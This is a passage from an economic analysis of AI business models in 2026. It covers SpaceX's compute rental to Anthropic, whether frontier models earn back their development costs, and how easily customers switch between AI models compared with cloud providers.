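SpaceX publishes one operating result for its whole AI division, which it renamed "Super Intelligence" in the third quarter. It reports advertising revenue from X separately but combines compute rent with subscriptions to Grok and X. Since the third quarter, that combined line has also included Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX bought. The next table separates these sources of revenue as far as the published figures allow, in billions of dollars. Figures for the first two quarters come from SpaceX's second-quarter results (SpaceX, 2026), and third-quarter revenue and spending come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

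| 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent from new compute contracts | – | 1.6 | at least 3.75 |
| Grok, subscriptions, Cursor and other services | 0.48 | 0.59 | at most 3.27 |
| Advertising on X | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Total revenue | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| Depreciation | 1.49 | 1.89 | – |
| Operating result | −2.47 | −1.26 | about +0.2 |
| Capital expenditure | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |

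The $3.75 billion is three months of Anthropic's full fee. Other compute customers may account for much of the $3.27 billion below it.

In the second quarter the division's revenue rose by $1.74 billion and its costs by only $0.53 billion. Renting was unusually profitable because SpaceX already owned most of the chips and had probably been recording their cost as research on Grok. Research spending fell by $0.2 billion that quarter, although depreciation rose, while the direct cost of revenue rose by $0.65 billion. If all of that $0.65 billion came from the new contracts, renting earned about $0.95 billion and the rest of the division lost about $2.2 billion. If SpaceX builds a data centre specifically for tenants, its costs will count against the rental business from the start.

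SpaceX also publishes an adjusted profit that leaves out depreciation and pay in shares. Fortune (2026) reported that the compute contracts had made this measure positive for the AI division in the second quarter, at $1.1 billion. But the main cost for a company that rents out chips is that the chips wear out, and depreciation that quarter was $1.9 billion.

### The first profit as a public company

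SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion on revenue of $14.6 billion in the third quarter, after an operating loss of $143 million in the second (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Net income was $4.4 billion, so about $1.6 billion of it came from items not counted in operating profit. Condon (2026), in *SpaceX turns a profit after a string of losses*, attributed the profit to the satellite service and the leasing of computing power.

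Starlink's division made $2.37 billion of the operating profit. The AI and rocket divisions together made the other $0.4 billion, after losing $1.8 billion in the second quarter. The AI division's share can only be estimated. Its revenue rose $6.7 billion from a year earlier and its costs rose $4.6 billion, so its operating result improved by about $2.1 billion. It lost $3.9 billion in the second half of 2025. If half of that loss came in the third quarter, the division made about $0.2 billion in the same quarter a year later.

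Anthropic's $3.75 billion payment was half of the division's revenue and more than the whole company's operating profit. If the chips had sat idle, SpaceX would have made an operating loss of about $1 billion, minus some savings on electricity. It would probably have found another customer, but perhaps not at the same price. The payment may also have been the largest part of Anthropic's $5.0 billion bill for short-term compute that quarter, but Anthropic does not say how much of that went to SpaceX.

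### One large tenant

AWS pools demand from many customers, but SpaceX cannot do this when it rents a fixed block of chips to one company. If one of 100 equal-sized customers leaves a cloud provider, the provider loses 1% of its revenue and can use the machines for the other 99. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would lose about half of its AI revenue on three months' notice.

Anthropic will have a reason to leave once the capacity it has ordered on long contracts arrives. SpaceX's position resembles WeWork's because its chips should last several years and its bonds fall due between 2031 and 2056, while its largest tenant has promised to pay for only the next 90 days. SpaceX is better protected than WeWork was, since it could use the chips for Grok and had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June.

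Gerut names Google among the new tenants, and *Making Life Multiplanetary*, an unsigned web page about SpaceX, puts Google's contract at $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. If that is right, Google and Anthropic would together pay about $6.5 billion a quarter. A second tenant helps, but Google also develops AI and has its own data centres, so both tenants might need less rented capacity at the same time.

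Craig Moffett, an analyst quoted in EconoTimes, argues that businesses outside the technology sector must eventually pay for the AI boom. SpaceX has not disclosed how much of its AI revenue comes from such businesses. AWS had early users outside the technology sector, such as the New York Times.

### Chips without the software

Anthropic rents chips, storage and fast connections between them from SpaceX, and runs its own models on them. It pays about $3,850 a month for each chip, or $5.27 an hour. SpaceX cannot rent the same chip to two customers at once, whereas AWS can sell the same database program to many customers.

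SpaceX's closest equivalents to Amazon's databases are Grok and Cursor. It agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, more than the $52.7 billion its AI business spent on buildings and equipment from the start of 2025 to September 2026. The price suggests that SpaceX does not expect to rely only on renting out its computers. Programmers who use Cursor every day may be slower to leave than companies that rent its computers, which can move their software elsewhere. The programmers' work also gives SpaceX data for training Grok. But if Cursor succeeds, its users will need compute that SpaceX could otherwise rent out.

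### High rents now, or lower costs for good

A rental business can earn a high margin because its costs are lower than its rivals' or because what it rents out is scarce. Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026) reported Musk's warning that chip production was not growing fast enough to meet demand for AI. Such a shortage raises rents for every chip owner, including inefficient ones.

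Suppose a chip costs $50,000, including its share of the building and other equipment. That is about what $33 million per megawatt implies if each chip accounts for 1.5 kilowatts. Suppose also that power, repairs and staff cost $4,000 a year per chip, and that a tenant pays for every hour. The next table shows what the owner keeps in a year, after depreciation, at the price Anthropic pays and at two lower prices.

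| Rent per hour | Rent per year | Left if the chip lasts five years | Left if it lasts three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.27 | $46,200 | $32,200 | $25,500 |
| $2.50 | $21,900 | $7,900 | $1,200 |
| $1.50 | $13,100 | −$900 | −$7,500 |

At the price Anthropic pays, the owner recovers the cost of the chip in only about 14 months, but a tenant who left after six months would have repaid less than half of it. At $2.50 an hour the margin over five years is 36%, close to that of AWS. At $1.50 the owner loses money. If today's rent fell by half, most of the profit would disappear, and the owner would still have the same chips to pay for.

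SpaceX claims lasting advantages, including speed. It says the industry takes about two years to bring a new 100-megawatt data centre into use, while the first part of Colossus took four months. At the rent Anthropic pays, 20 extra months of use are worth about $77,000 per chip, more than the chip's assumed cost. The comparison overstates SpaceX's advantage because the company began with a factory shell instead of an empty site. Being early is also worth much less once there is enough capacity for everyone.

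SpaceX would keep its advantage in construction costs after the shortage ends. If the draft prospectus was right and the benchmark is about $11 million per megawatt, SpaceX saves about $8 million per megawatt. That might make a complete data centre 20% cheaper than a rival's, but the saving is too small to protect the owner if rents fell by half. SpaceX also has to buy its main chips from Nvidia, as many rivals do, whereas Amazon designs some of its own.

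SpaceX plans to close that gap through Terafab, a chip-making venture with Tesla and Intel. It also plans to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight would supply nearly free power, from as early as 2028. Neither plan can account for the profits of 2026. The partners had not agreed on any specific Terafab projects when SpaceX published its June prospectus, which also warns investors that orbital computing may never be commercially viable.

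### Who else could rent out spare compute

OpenAI and Anthropic could not easily rent out computers as SpaceX does, because they rent most of their own compute and need all of it. SpaceX had chips to spare during a shortage because it had built data centres on the scale of a leading AI developer's but had far fewer customers. About 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features in March 2026, far fewer than use ChatGPT.

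Renting out computers therefore protects a developer that owns its data centres if its own models disappoint while other companies' models sell well, but offers little protection against a general slump in demand for AI. Gartner, a research firm, forecasts that by 2030 more than 80% of the specialist companies that rent out AI compute will have lost their independence, according to EconoTimes. Gartner estimates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by then and will get at most $3.6 trillion from AI.

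SpaceX is now building capacity specifically for tenants, which is closer to what Amazon did with AWS. This makes the rent a less reliable source of profit, because it has to cover the whole cost of new machines. Peers reports in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that SpaceX used $16 billion of cash in the second quarter, twice its revenue. Boucher (2026) reports in *SpaceX Q3 2026* that its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, expects capital spending to rise from $19.6 billion in the third quarter to between $35 billion and $40 billion in the fourth. The AI division spent $16.4 billion in the third quarter. If the equipment lasts five years, that spending will add about $0.8 billion to the division's depreciation every quarter, roughly four times what the division is estimated to have earned.

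## Whether a model earns back its cost before it is replaced

A chip that SpaceX rents out should earn money for several years. An AI model can lose its customers to a better one within months, so it has much less time to earn back its cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that models do earn back their cost, and that the usual accounting for developers hides this.

### Each model as a separate company

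Amodei made the argument in an August 2025 podcast interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, titled *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He imagined a developer that trains a model every year, earns twice its cost in revenue the following year, and spends ten times as much on the next one. His figures are below, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next | Result |
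|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| 2025 | 2.0 | −10.0 | −8.0 |

The developer's losses grow about tenfold a year, although both models that have reached the market earned twice their cost. Amodei explains that while one company pays off, "you're founding another company that's much more expensive". The same reasoning applies to Lee's coffee chain, with new branches instead of new models.

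Amodei chose these numbers for illustration, and they leave out the cost of inference. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (2026), an article about the interview, objects that his argument assumes that every model will earn about twice its cost, and that customers will value each improvement enough to keep that true when the next model costs ten times as much.

### The condition for payback

Suppose a model costs *T* to develop and brings in revenue of *R* a year for *L* years, at a gross margin of *g*. It pays back its cost if

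*g* × *R* × *L* > *T*.

In Amodei's example, *R* is twice *T*, *L* is one year and *g* is effectively 100%, so the model earns 2*T*. The same model would earn 86% of its cost at OpenAI's 2025 gross margin of 43%, and 1.7 times its cost at the 85% that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026.

A developer breaks even in a year when *g* times that year's revenue covers its spending on the next model and its other overheads. This condition is harder to meet than the one for a single model, so a developer can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable.

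A hypothetical developer spends $1 billion on its first model and three times as much on each later model as on the one before. Each model sells for one year and brings in revenue of twice its cost, at a gross margin of 75%. Overheads take 10% of revenue. The developer stops after four models.

| Year | Revenue | Gross profit | Overheads | Next model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | −1.0 | −1.0 |
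| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.2 | −3.0 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 4.5 | −0.6 | −9.0 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 18.0 | 13.5 | −1.8 | −27.0 | −15.3 |
| 5 | 54.0 | 40.5 | −5.4 | – | +35.1 |

Every model here earns 1.3 times its cost after overheads. The four models cost $40 billion in total, so the developer ends up $12 billion ahead, but it loses money for four years and makes all its profit in the fifth. If it had spent $27 billion on a fifth model that year, the same as on the fourth, it would still have made $8.1 billion. If it had tripled its spending again, to $81 billion, it would have lost $45.9 billion.

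### When the losses stop

In this example, the losses stop once the next model costs no more than 1.3 times as much as the current one. Selling each model for longer also helps. Suppose the developer replaces its model every *L* years and develops one successor in that time. The next table shows its profit or loss over the current model's life, per dollar that model cost.

| The current model sells for | Next model costs the same | Next model costs twice as much | Next model costs three times as much |
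|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −0.35 | −1.35 | −2.35 |
| 1 year | +0.30 | −0.70 | −1.70 |
| 2 years | +1.60 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| 3 years | +2.90 | +1.90 | +0.90 |

A model that is on sale for less than about nine months doesn't earn back its cost, so the developer in the top row loses money even if it holds spending flat. If each model sells for three years, the developer makes money even while costs triple with each generation.

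Amodei described two ways the growth might end. In one, developers can no longer build larger models, spending levels off, and a large and very profitable business remains. In the other, models stop getting better, and developers take a single loss on the last one before the business returns to its earlier scale.

That single loss could exceed the profits from all the earlier models. Suppose the fourth model in the example is no better than the third and brings in the same $18 billion. After serving customers and paying overheads, the developer has $11.7 billion left to cover the model's $27 billion cost, so it loses $15.3 billion. The first three models together made a profit of only $3.9 billion. When costs triple each time, the newest model costs about twice as much as all the earlier ones combined, so a record of profitable models is weak evidence that the next one will be profitable.

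### Whether GPT-5 paid for itself

Epoch AI applied a similar test to OpenAI's GPT-5 in January 2026 and revised its figures that March. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model, so Epoch AI counted everything the company sold between GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. It estimated revenue of $6 billion and inference costs of $4 billion. Marketing, administration and non-research staff used up almost exactly the remaining $2 billion, before OpenAI paid Microsoft its share of revenue.

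Epoch AI counted OpenAI's research spending in the four months before GPT-5's release, about $5 billion, as the cost of developing the model. Gross profit was about $2 billion, or 40% of that cost. At 45%, the top of Epoch AI's range for gross margin, gross profit would have been $2.7 billion. Epoch AI also estimated that free users took 40% to 50% of inference compute. If half of the $4 billion cost of running the model were counted as marketing for that reason, gross profit would have been $4 billion, still less than the development cost.

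OpenAI's audited accounts, released later, show a higher gross margin than Epoch AI assumed but also higher research spending. With the audited figures, gross profit over the period would be about $2.6 billion and the research would cost about $6.7 billion, so gross profit would again cover roughly 40% of the research cost.

The calculation's weak point is the choice of four months of research. Epoch AI says there is no clean way to decide which spending belongs to GPT-5, because earlier reasoning models contributed to it and some of the work will help GPT-6. When Epoch AI added three months of GPT-5.2, gross profit rose to about $4 billion, against development costs of more than $7 billion. It thought another three months might close the gap, but at February's rate of $700 million a month, that would have taken a little over four months.

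Comparing one year's research spending with the following year's gross profit avoids having to match research to models. In the next table, OpenAI's 2026 figure is its 2025 margin applied to its forecast revenue of $35 billion. For Anthropic, the spending column includes all 2025 costs, because that total is enough to answer the question.

| Spending to recover | Gross profit afterwards | Share recovered |
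|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research in 2024, $7.8 billion | 2025, $5.6 billion | 71% |
| OpenAI's research in 2025, $19.2 billion | 2026, about $14.9 billion | 78% |
| All of Anthropic's costs in 2025, about $13 billion | First half of 2026, $13.9 billion | more than 100% |

This test favors both companies, because some of the later gross profit comes from research they did in the later period. OpenAI still falls short, and would need a gross margin of about 55% in 2026 to recover its 2025 research costs within the year. Anthropic needed only six months to recover its research costs. Amodei's description seems to fit Anthropic well, at least up to the middle of 2026, but doesn't yet fit OpenAI.

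### How long Anthropic's models keep selling

Anthropic told investors that models released in the six months before September had brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, concludes that each expensive generation must create enough extra demand to justify its cost, because customers move to newer models quickly.

Much of that 80% is due to growth, though. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, nearly all from models that would count as old by September, and $17.0 billion in the third. If spending on the old models had stayed flat, new models would still have brought in 72% of third-quarter revenue. Since they brought in at least 80%, revenue from the old models fell to at most $3.4 billion, a drop of at least 28% in two quarters. At that rate, a model's revenue would halve in about a year. The decline may be much faster,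 because 80% is only a minimum.

Some customers moved because the new model did the same work for less. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that customers pay 40% less per task with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. A customer who switched would have to run two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to collect the same revenue.

This complicates Amodei's method of crediting a new model with everything it sells. Opus 5.5 adds all of a customer's spending if the customer would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, but only the change in spending if the customer would have stayed with Opus 5, and that change may be negative. The return on a new model depends on how many customers are in each group, which accounts cannot show.

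A developer also keeps some revenue after a rival overtakes it. Epoch AI thinks Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed GPT-5's base model within three months, yet OpenAI's revenue rose from about $1.7 billion in December to $2.1 billion in February. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter of 2026, when people disliked several of its Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47%, though growth had slowed. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calls the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances. A shortage of compute could have caused it as easily as a weaker product.

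### What the research money buys

In Amodei's example, a developer's costs grow because its training runs keep getting larger. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps) in training. He credited algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting more out of the same compute.

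A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $370 million at the $5.27 an hour that Anthropic pays SpaceX for a chip. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, so the run takes about 69 million chip-hours. Newer chips do more work in an hour, so the real cost is probably lower.

Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research in the first half of 2026, enough for 26 such runs, and it released far fewer models than that. Its largest models may each have cost more than one such run. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's wording leaves room for the biggest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, to have exceeded 10²⁶. He considered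 a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0, which would cost about $1.1 billion on the same assumptions, a small part of the research budget.

Most of the money must therefore go on other things, such as experiments, failed attempts, salaries, data and models that Anthropic has not released. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025 covers a similar range of spending. Of about $15 billion, Epoch AI assigned $8.3 billion to all research compute, $4.6 billion to staff and $1 billion to data.

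This supports Amodei in one respect. A better training method can improve every model that follows, so part of *T* lasts longer than the model it helped to make. A developer can also use the same pretrained base for several successive models. Before reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model to predict text, and the size of its errors at that stage is its pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, so Anthropic had improved the product twice without any real gain in pretraining.

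But the same facts undermine his first ending, in which spending levels off because models can't get any larger. If progress comes mainly from research on methods, a limit on model size doesn't limit spending. Spending would level off only when further research stopped paying off or became cheaper. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that AI's growing role in algorithm research may speed up progress even without much larger training runs. That could make each improvement cheaper, or give every developer a reason to attempt more of them.

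Rivals can also learn a developer's methods by hiring its researchers or studying its model's answers. If a rival can match a $10 billion model after six months, the developer in Amodei's example collects only half of the expected $20 billion in revenue before it has to cut its price. At any gross margin under 100%, that is too little to cover the model's cost.

### Investment or running cost

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic but reject the idea behind it. If a developer has to release a new model every few months to keep its existing customers, then research is a running cost, like beans for a coffee shop, and has to be subtracted before the business can be called profitable. Where's Your Ed At's *Why everybody is losing money on AI* says developers call inference profitable only by leaving out training, staff, marketing and every other cost. It adds that OpenAI would have lost $2.2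 billion in 2024 even without the cost of training.

That article also said that no model developer was profitable, which stopped being true when Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. American accounting rules require companies to count most research as an expense in the year they do it, so an operating result already treats research as the sceptic wants. Amodei is asking investors to spread a model's cost over the time it is on sale, as a company does with a machine, which is more favourable than the treatment in the accounts.

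The difference this makes depends on *L*. In year 4 of the example, the developer reports a loss of $15.3 billion. If it counted the $9 billion cost of the model it was selling that year, instead of the $27 billion cost of the next one, it would report a profit of $2.7 billion. If a model lasts four months, as GPT-5 did, its whole cost falls within a year under either method, and the only remaining dispute is how much the next model will earn.

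The underlying disagreement is about how much a developer must spend to keep its current revenue. Suppose the developer in year 4 could keep its $18 billion of revenue by spending another $9 billion, the cost of its current model. It would then have a sound business earning $2.7 billion a year, and the other $18 billion of its $27 billion in spending would be a bet on growth that it could decline. But if rivals are all spending $27 billion and customers follow the best model, the developer has to spend $27 billion to keep its revenue. The sceptic is right in that case, and in any case where keeping that revenue takes more than $11.7 billion.

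The strongest evidence against the sceptic is Anthropic's growth. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, which it could not have achieved by spending only to keep existing customers. Epoch AI argues more generally that even an unprofitable model can attract customers and investors for a successor that earns far more. It also thinks some developers may settle into specialities, as Anthropic did with programming, and keep customers for longer. But growth this fast can hide how much a company must spend just to maintain its revenue, because a company whose revenue doubles every few months never has to find out what it would lose by spending less. Anthropic will have a better idea of this when its growth slows.

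### Stopping

Amazon's sales kept rising after it cut its spending on warehouses, because a warehouse built for one Christmas was just as useful the next. Had it stopped building altogether, it would have kept its warehouses, its returning customers and a business that already covered its own costs. If AWS stopped buying servers today, it would immediately have to turn customers away, but Amazon estimates that its existing servers would keep earning money for about five years.

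Amodei has given little sign that he thinks a developer could do the same. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, in Fortune). Lorica expects that cutting research would raise margins for a while but give competitors an opening.

The accounts give a rough idea of what Anthropic would keep if it ended all research. In the third quarter its revenue was running at $68 billion a year. In the first half, it had about 55 cents left of each dollar of revenue after paying for everything except research. One column of the table assumes that revenue falls by 28% every six months after research ends, the slowest rate at which customers could have been leaving its older models. The other assumes that revenue halves every six months. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

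| | Revenue falls 28% every six months | Revenue halves every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the first year | 42 | 25 |
| Left in the first year | 23 | 14 |
| Left in the second year | 12 | 3.5 |
| Left over all future years | 48 | 19 |

So Anthropic could pass McDonald's test of being profitable if it had to be, but its profits would not last long. The total in the better column is about 3% of the $1.5 trillion at which investors valued the company when it listed. Nearly all of that valuation is for models that Anthropic has yet to make. The slower rate may even be too fast, because customers who left older Claude models mostly moved to newer ones, and some would have stayed if there had been nothing newer to buy.

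The table also assumes that Anthropic could get rid of the compute it no longer needed for research. About $70 billion of its commitments fall due within a year, more than its revenue in either column. Anthropic might rent out the spare capacity, as SpaceX does, but only while compute is scarce.

Stopping would cost each developer much less if they all did it together. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company adopt common limits and not pass them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied that he was eager to work on shared measures but wanted limits based on more than pretraining loss. Both men gave safety as the reason. Such limits would also let developers sell each covered model for longer. In the table of selling lives, a developer with a one-year life and tripling costs loses $1.70 on each dollar, while one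 with a two-year life and flat costs gains $1.60. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Developers outside the agreement, including those that publish open-weight models anyone can run, would have time to catch up while the limits held.

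## Whether customers can switch: cloud services and AI models compared

A developer that sells each model for longer still has to keep its customers from switching to a cheaper one. AWS keeps about 35 cents of each dollar of revenue partly because its customers rarely leave. Switching AI models takes a company far less work than switching cloud providers, and AI developers have been cutting their prices.

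### What holds a cloud customer

A company that leaves AWS after some years has to copy out its data, and cloud providers have charged for this by the gigabyte (an egress fee). It also has to rewrite every program that relies on a service only Amazon sells, such as one of Amazon's own databases, and retrain its staff on new tools. If it promised to spend a fixed sum over several years in return for a discount, it still owes whatever remains of that sum after it leaves.

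Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined all of these obstacles in its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) and found that fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area. Google had 5% to 10%. AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital.

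A low switching rate does not prove that customers are stuck, since satisfied customers stay too. But many told the CMA that moving would cost more than it was worth, and the CMA concluded that egress fees and technical differences between providers tied customers to their first provider. It cleared the discount contracts because rivals could compete with them profitably. To illustrate the possible cost of weak competition, the CMA calculated that prices 5% too high would cost British customers about £500 million a year, but it did not claim to have measured an overcharge.

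Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on cloud services. Moving to another provider would take five engineers a year, at $200,000 each, plus $40,000 in fees to transfer its data out, for a total of $1.04 million. Suppose another company spends the same amount on an AI model. Testing a replacement would take two engineers two weeks and cost about $15,000.

| | Cloud services | AI model |
|---|---|---|
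| Cost of moving | $1,040,000 | $15,000 |
| Yearly saving if a rival charges 15% less | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Time to recover the cost of moving | about 7 years | about 5 weeks |
| Discount that would repay the move in two years | 52% | 0.75% |

In this example, the cloud provider can charge far more than its rival before the customer has a reason to switch, while the model developer can charge only slightly more unless its model is better.

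In response to the CMA, AWS and Microsoft agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who move even one service, for at least 180 days, and to lower the fees for customers who use several clouds at once, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). They also promised products that directly connect their data centres to each other and to Google's. Microsoft pointed out that it had already abolished the fees worldwide for customers who switch, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. The CMA's inquiry had recommended considering special regulation of both companies' cloud businesses, but the CMA's board chose to keep negotiating over the cloud and to investigate Microsoft's business software instead.

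In the example, ending egress fees only cuts the cost of moving from $1,040,000 to $1,000,000. The main obstacle is rewriting the software, and the CMA expects AI coding agents to help with that "at least to a degree". If agents did three-quarters of the engineers' work, moving would cost $250,000, and a 15% discount would recover that in 20 months. AI could therefore weaken the customer lock-in that has supported AWS's margin.

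### Changing the model

A programmer can often replace one AI model with another by changing a setting in a coding tool. Programmers who use OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, change one line of text. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, concludes that models have become more of a commodity and that their developers have little protection from rivals. He is describing programmers who like trying new models. A bank would test a replacement for longer, but it would probably still need far less time than it needs to leave a cloud provider.

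Cloud marketplaces make switching models even easier. Lorica reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company that buys Claude through its Amazon account can choose another developer's model from the same list. The marketplace brings Anthropic customers it might not have reached alone, but Amazon keeps them as customers whichever model they choose.

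Many large companies also use several models at once. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* describes a survey of 100 chief information officers in which 44% said their companies were using Claude by December 2025, often alongside OpenAI's models. A company that uses both can move work from one developer to the other without signing a new contract.

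Spending can shift quickly when a new model appears. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and in the week of 7 September OpenRouter's users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. OpenRouter describes its users as developers and end users, and more than half of its use comes from outside the United States (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Large companies may move more slowly because they often negotiate contracts or buy through a cloud provider. Ramp, which handles payments for tens of thousands of businesses, found that 43.8% of American firms on its platform paid Anthropic in August and 39.8% paid OpenAI.

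In a 2024 survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which Willison (2024) quotes, 46% of organisations cited security and safety as a reason for changing AI models, 44% cited price and 42% cited performance.

### Market shares since 2023

Menlo Ventures' surveys give the longest series of market shares for models that businesses build into their own software. The earlier figures come from Willison and from Menlo's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), and the last two columns come from its *2026* (2026).

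| | End of 2023 | 2024 | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 34% | 25% | 27% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 24% | 32% | 40% | 55% |
| Google | – | – | 20% | 21% | 9% |

The mid-2025 column measures use and the last two measure spending, so small differences between them mean little. Google's figure understates its whole AI business because Google sells much of its AI inside its office software and cloud packages, as Pejic notes.

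Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from a16z, another venture capital firm, put OpenAI's share of large companies' AI spending at about 56% around the end of 2025, twice Menlo's figure. The two surveys asked different people, and Menlo's figures cover only models that companies call from their own programs, which leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions for staff.

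The developers' accounts provide a check that does not depend on either investor. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, which would be $13.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with roughly $5 billion for OpenAI's sales to businesses. This gap is wider than Menlo's 55% to 31%, so Menlo does not seem to have exaggerated Anthropic's lead by then.

OpenAI lost half its share in under two years, which would be extraordinary in cloud computing. But market share doesn't measure how many customers left. Menlo estimates that business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026. If spending on these models grew at the same rate, Google's sales more than doubled while its share fell from 21% to 9%. Much of the change in shares must come from new spending going to whichever model was best at the time.

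### What might hold an AI customer

Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, may be harder to replace than a model that answers questions. Suppose an insurer has an agent that reads claims, looks up policies and approves small payments. The security team has decided which databases it may open, auditors rely on its logs, and the agent's memory records how staff settled unusual cases. The insurer could put a new model into this system after some testing. Replacing the whole system would be much more like leaving a cloud provider, because the insurer would have to connect its data again, repeat the security approval and rebuild the memory.

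Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a note for the research firm PitchBook, expects that how deeply an AI company is embedded with its customers will decide whether it keeps them. He argues that whoever owns the approved system can send difficult steps to an expensive model and easy ones to a cheap model, and profit from both. In an interview for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, he listed becoming this deeply embedded among the hurdles Anthropic still faces.

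Businesses are wary of giving a model developer control of their AI agents. In August 2026, Marshall surveyed 169 organisations with at least 100 employees. About a quarter expected a model developer's service to control their agents by the end of the year, while a third expected to combine such a service with outside tools. The organisations' most common worry about relying on a developer was losing the flexibility to use other models and tools.

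Of 75 organisations using OpenAI's agent platform, 52 had made it their main one, compared with 17 of 45 for Anthropic's. The survey's leader has changed almost every month as its sample changed, so the exact ranking is unreliable. Still, if Anthropic leads in spending and trails in platforms, its customers are paying mainly for its models, which are easier to replace than platforms.

### How fast prices are falling

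AI developers charge by the *token*, a short word or part of one. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Estimates vary widely with the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that put the yearly fall at anywhere from 10-fold to 1,000-fold. It also cites a study that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on a harder one.

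The price customers pay per token falls more slowly than this because they keep moving to better models. Woolf reports that the average price per token on one service that sells access to many models fell to 43% of its April level by October, while total spending rose. At that rate, the price would fall about fivefold in a year.

The next table shows the price of one long coding session with successive models, using the list prices that Woolf collected. An agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, so developers cache it and charge less for the cached tokens. The session uses 10 million cached tokens, 200,000 new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens.

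| Model | Date of price, 2026 | Cost of the session |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | $9.00 |
| The same, after a temporary cut | 21 August | $6.80 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | $3.40 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | $2.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | $8.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | $4.80 |

OpenAI's price fell by 73% in about three months, and Anthropic's fell by 44% in two. Neither company was selling a worse product. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to Astra, OpenAI's much more expensive flagship. An OpenAI spokesperson told Franzen (2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*) that the September prices were permanent. On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, at half its predecessor's price (吕, 2026, *Anthropic交表同日，OpenAI新模型价格砍半*).

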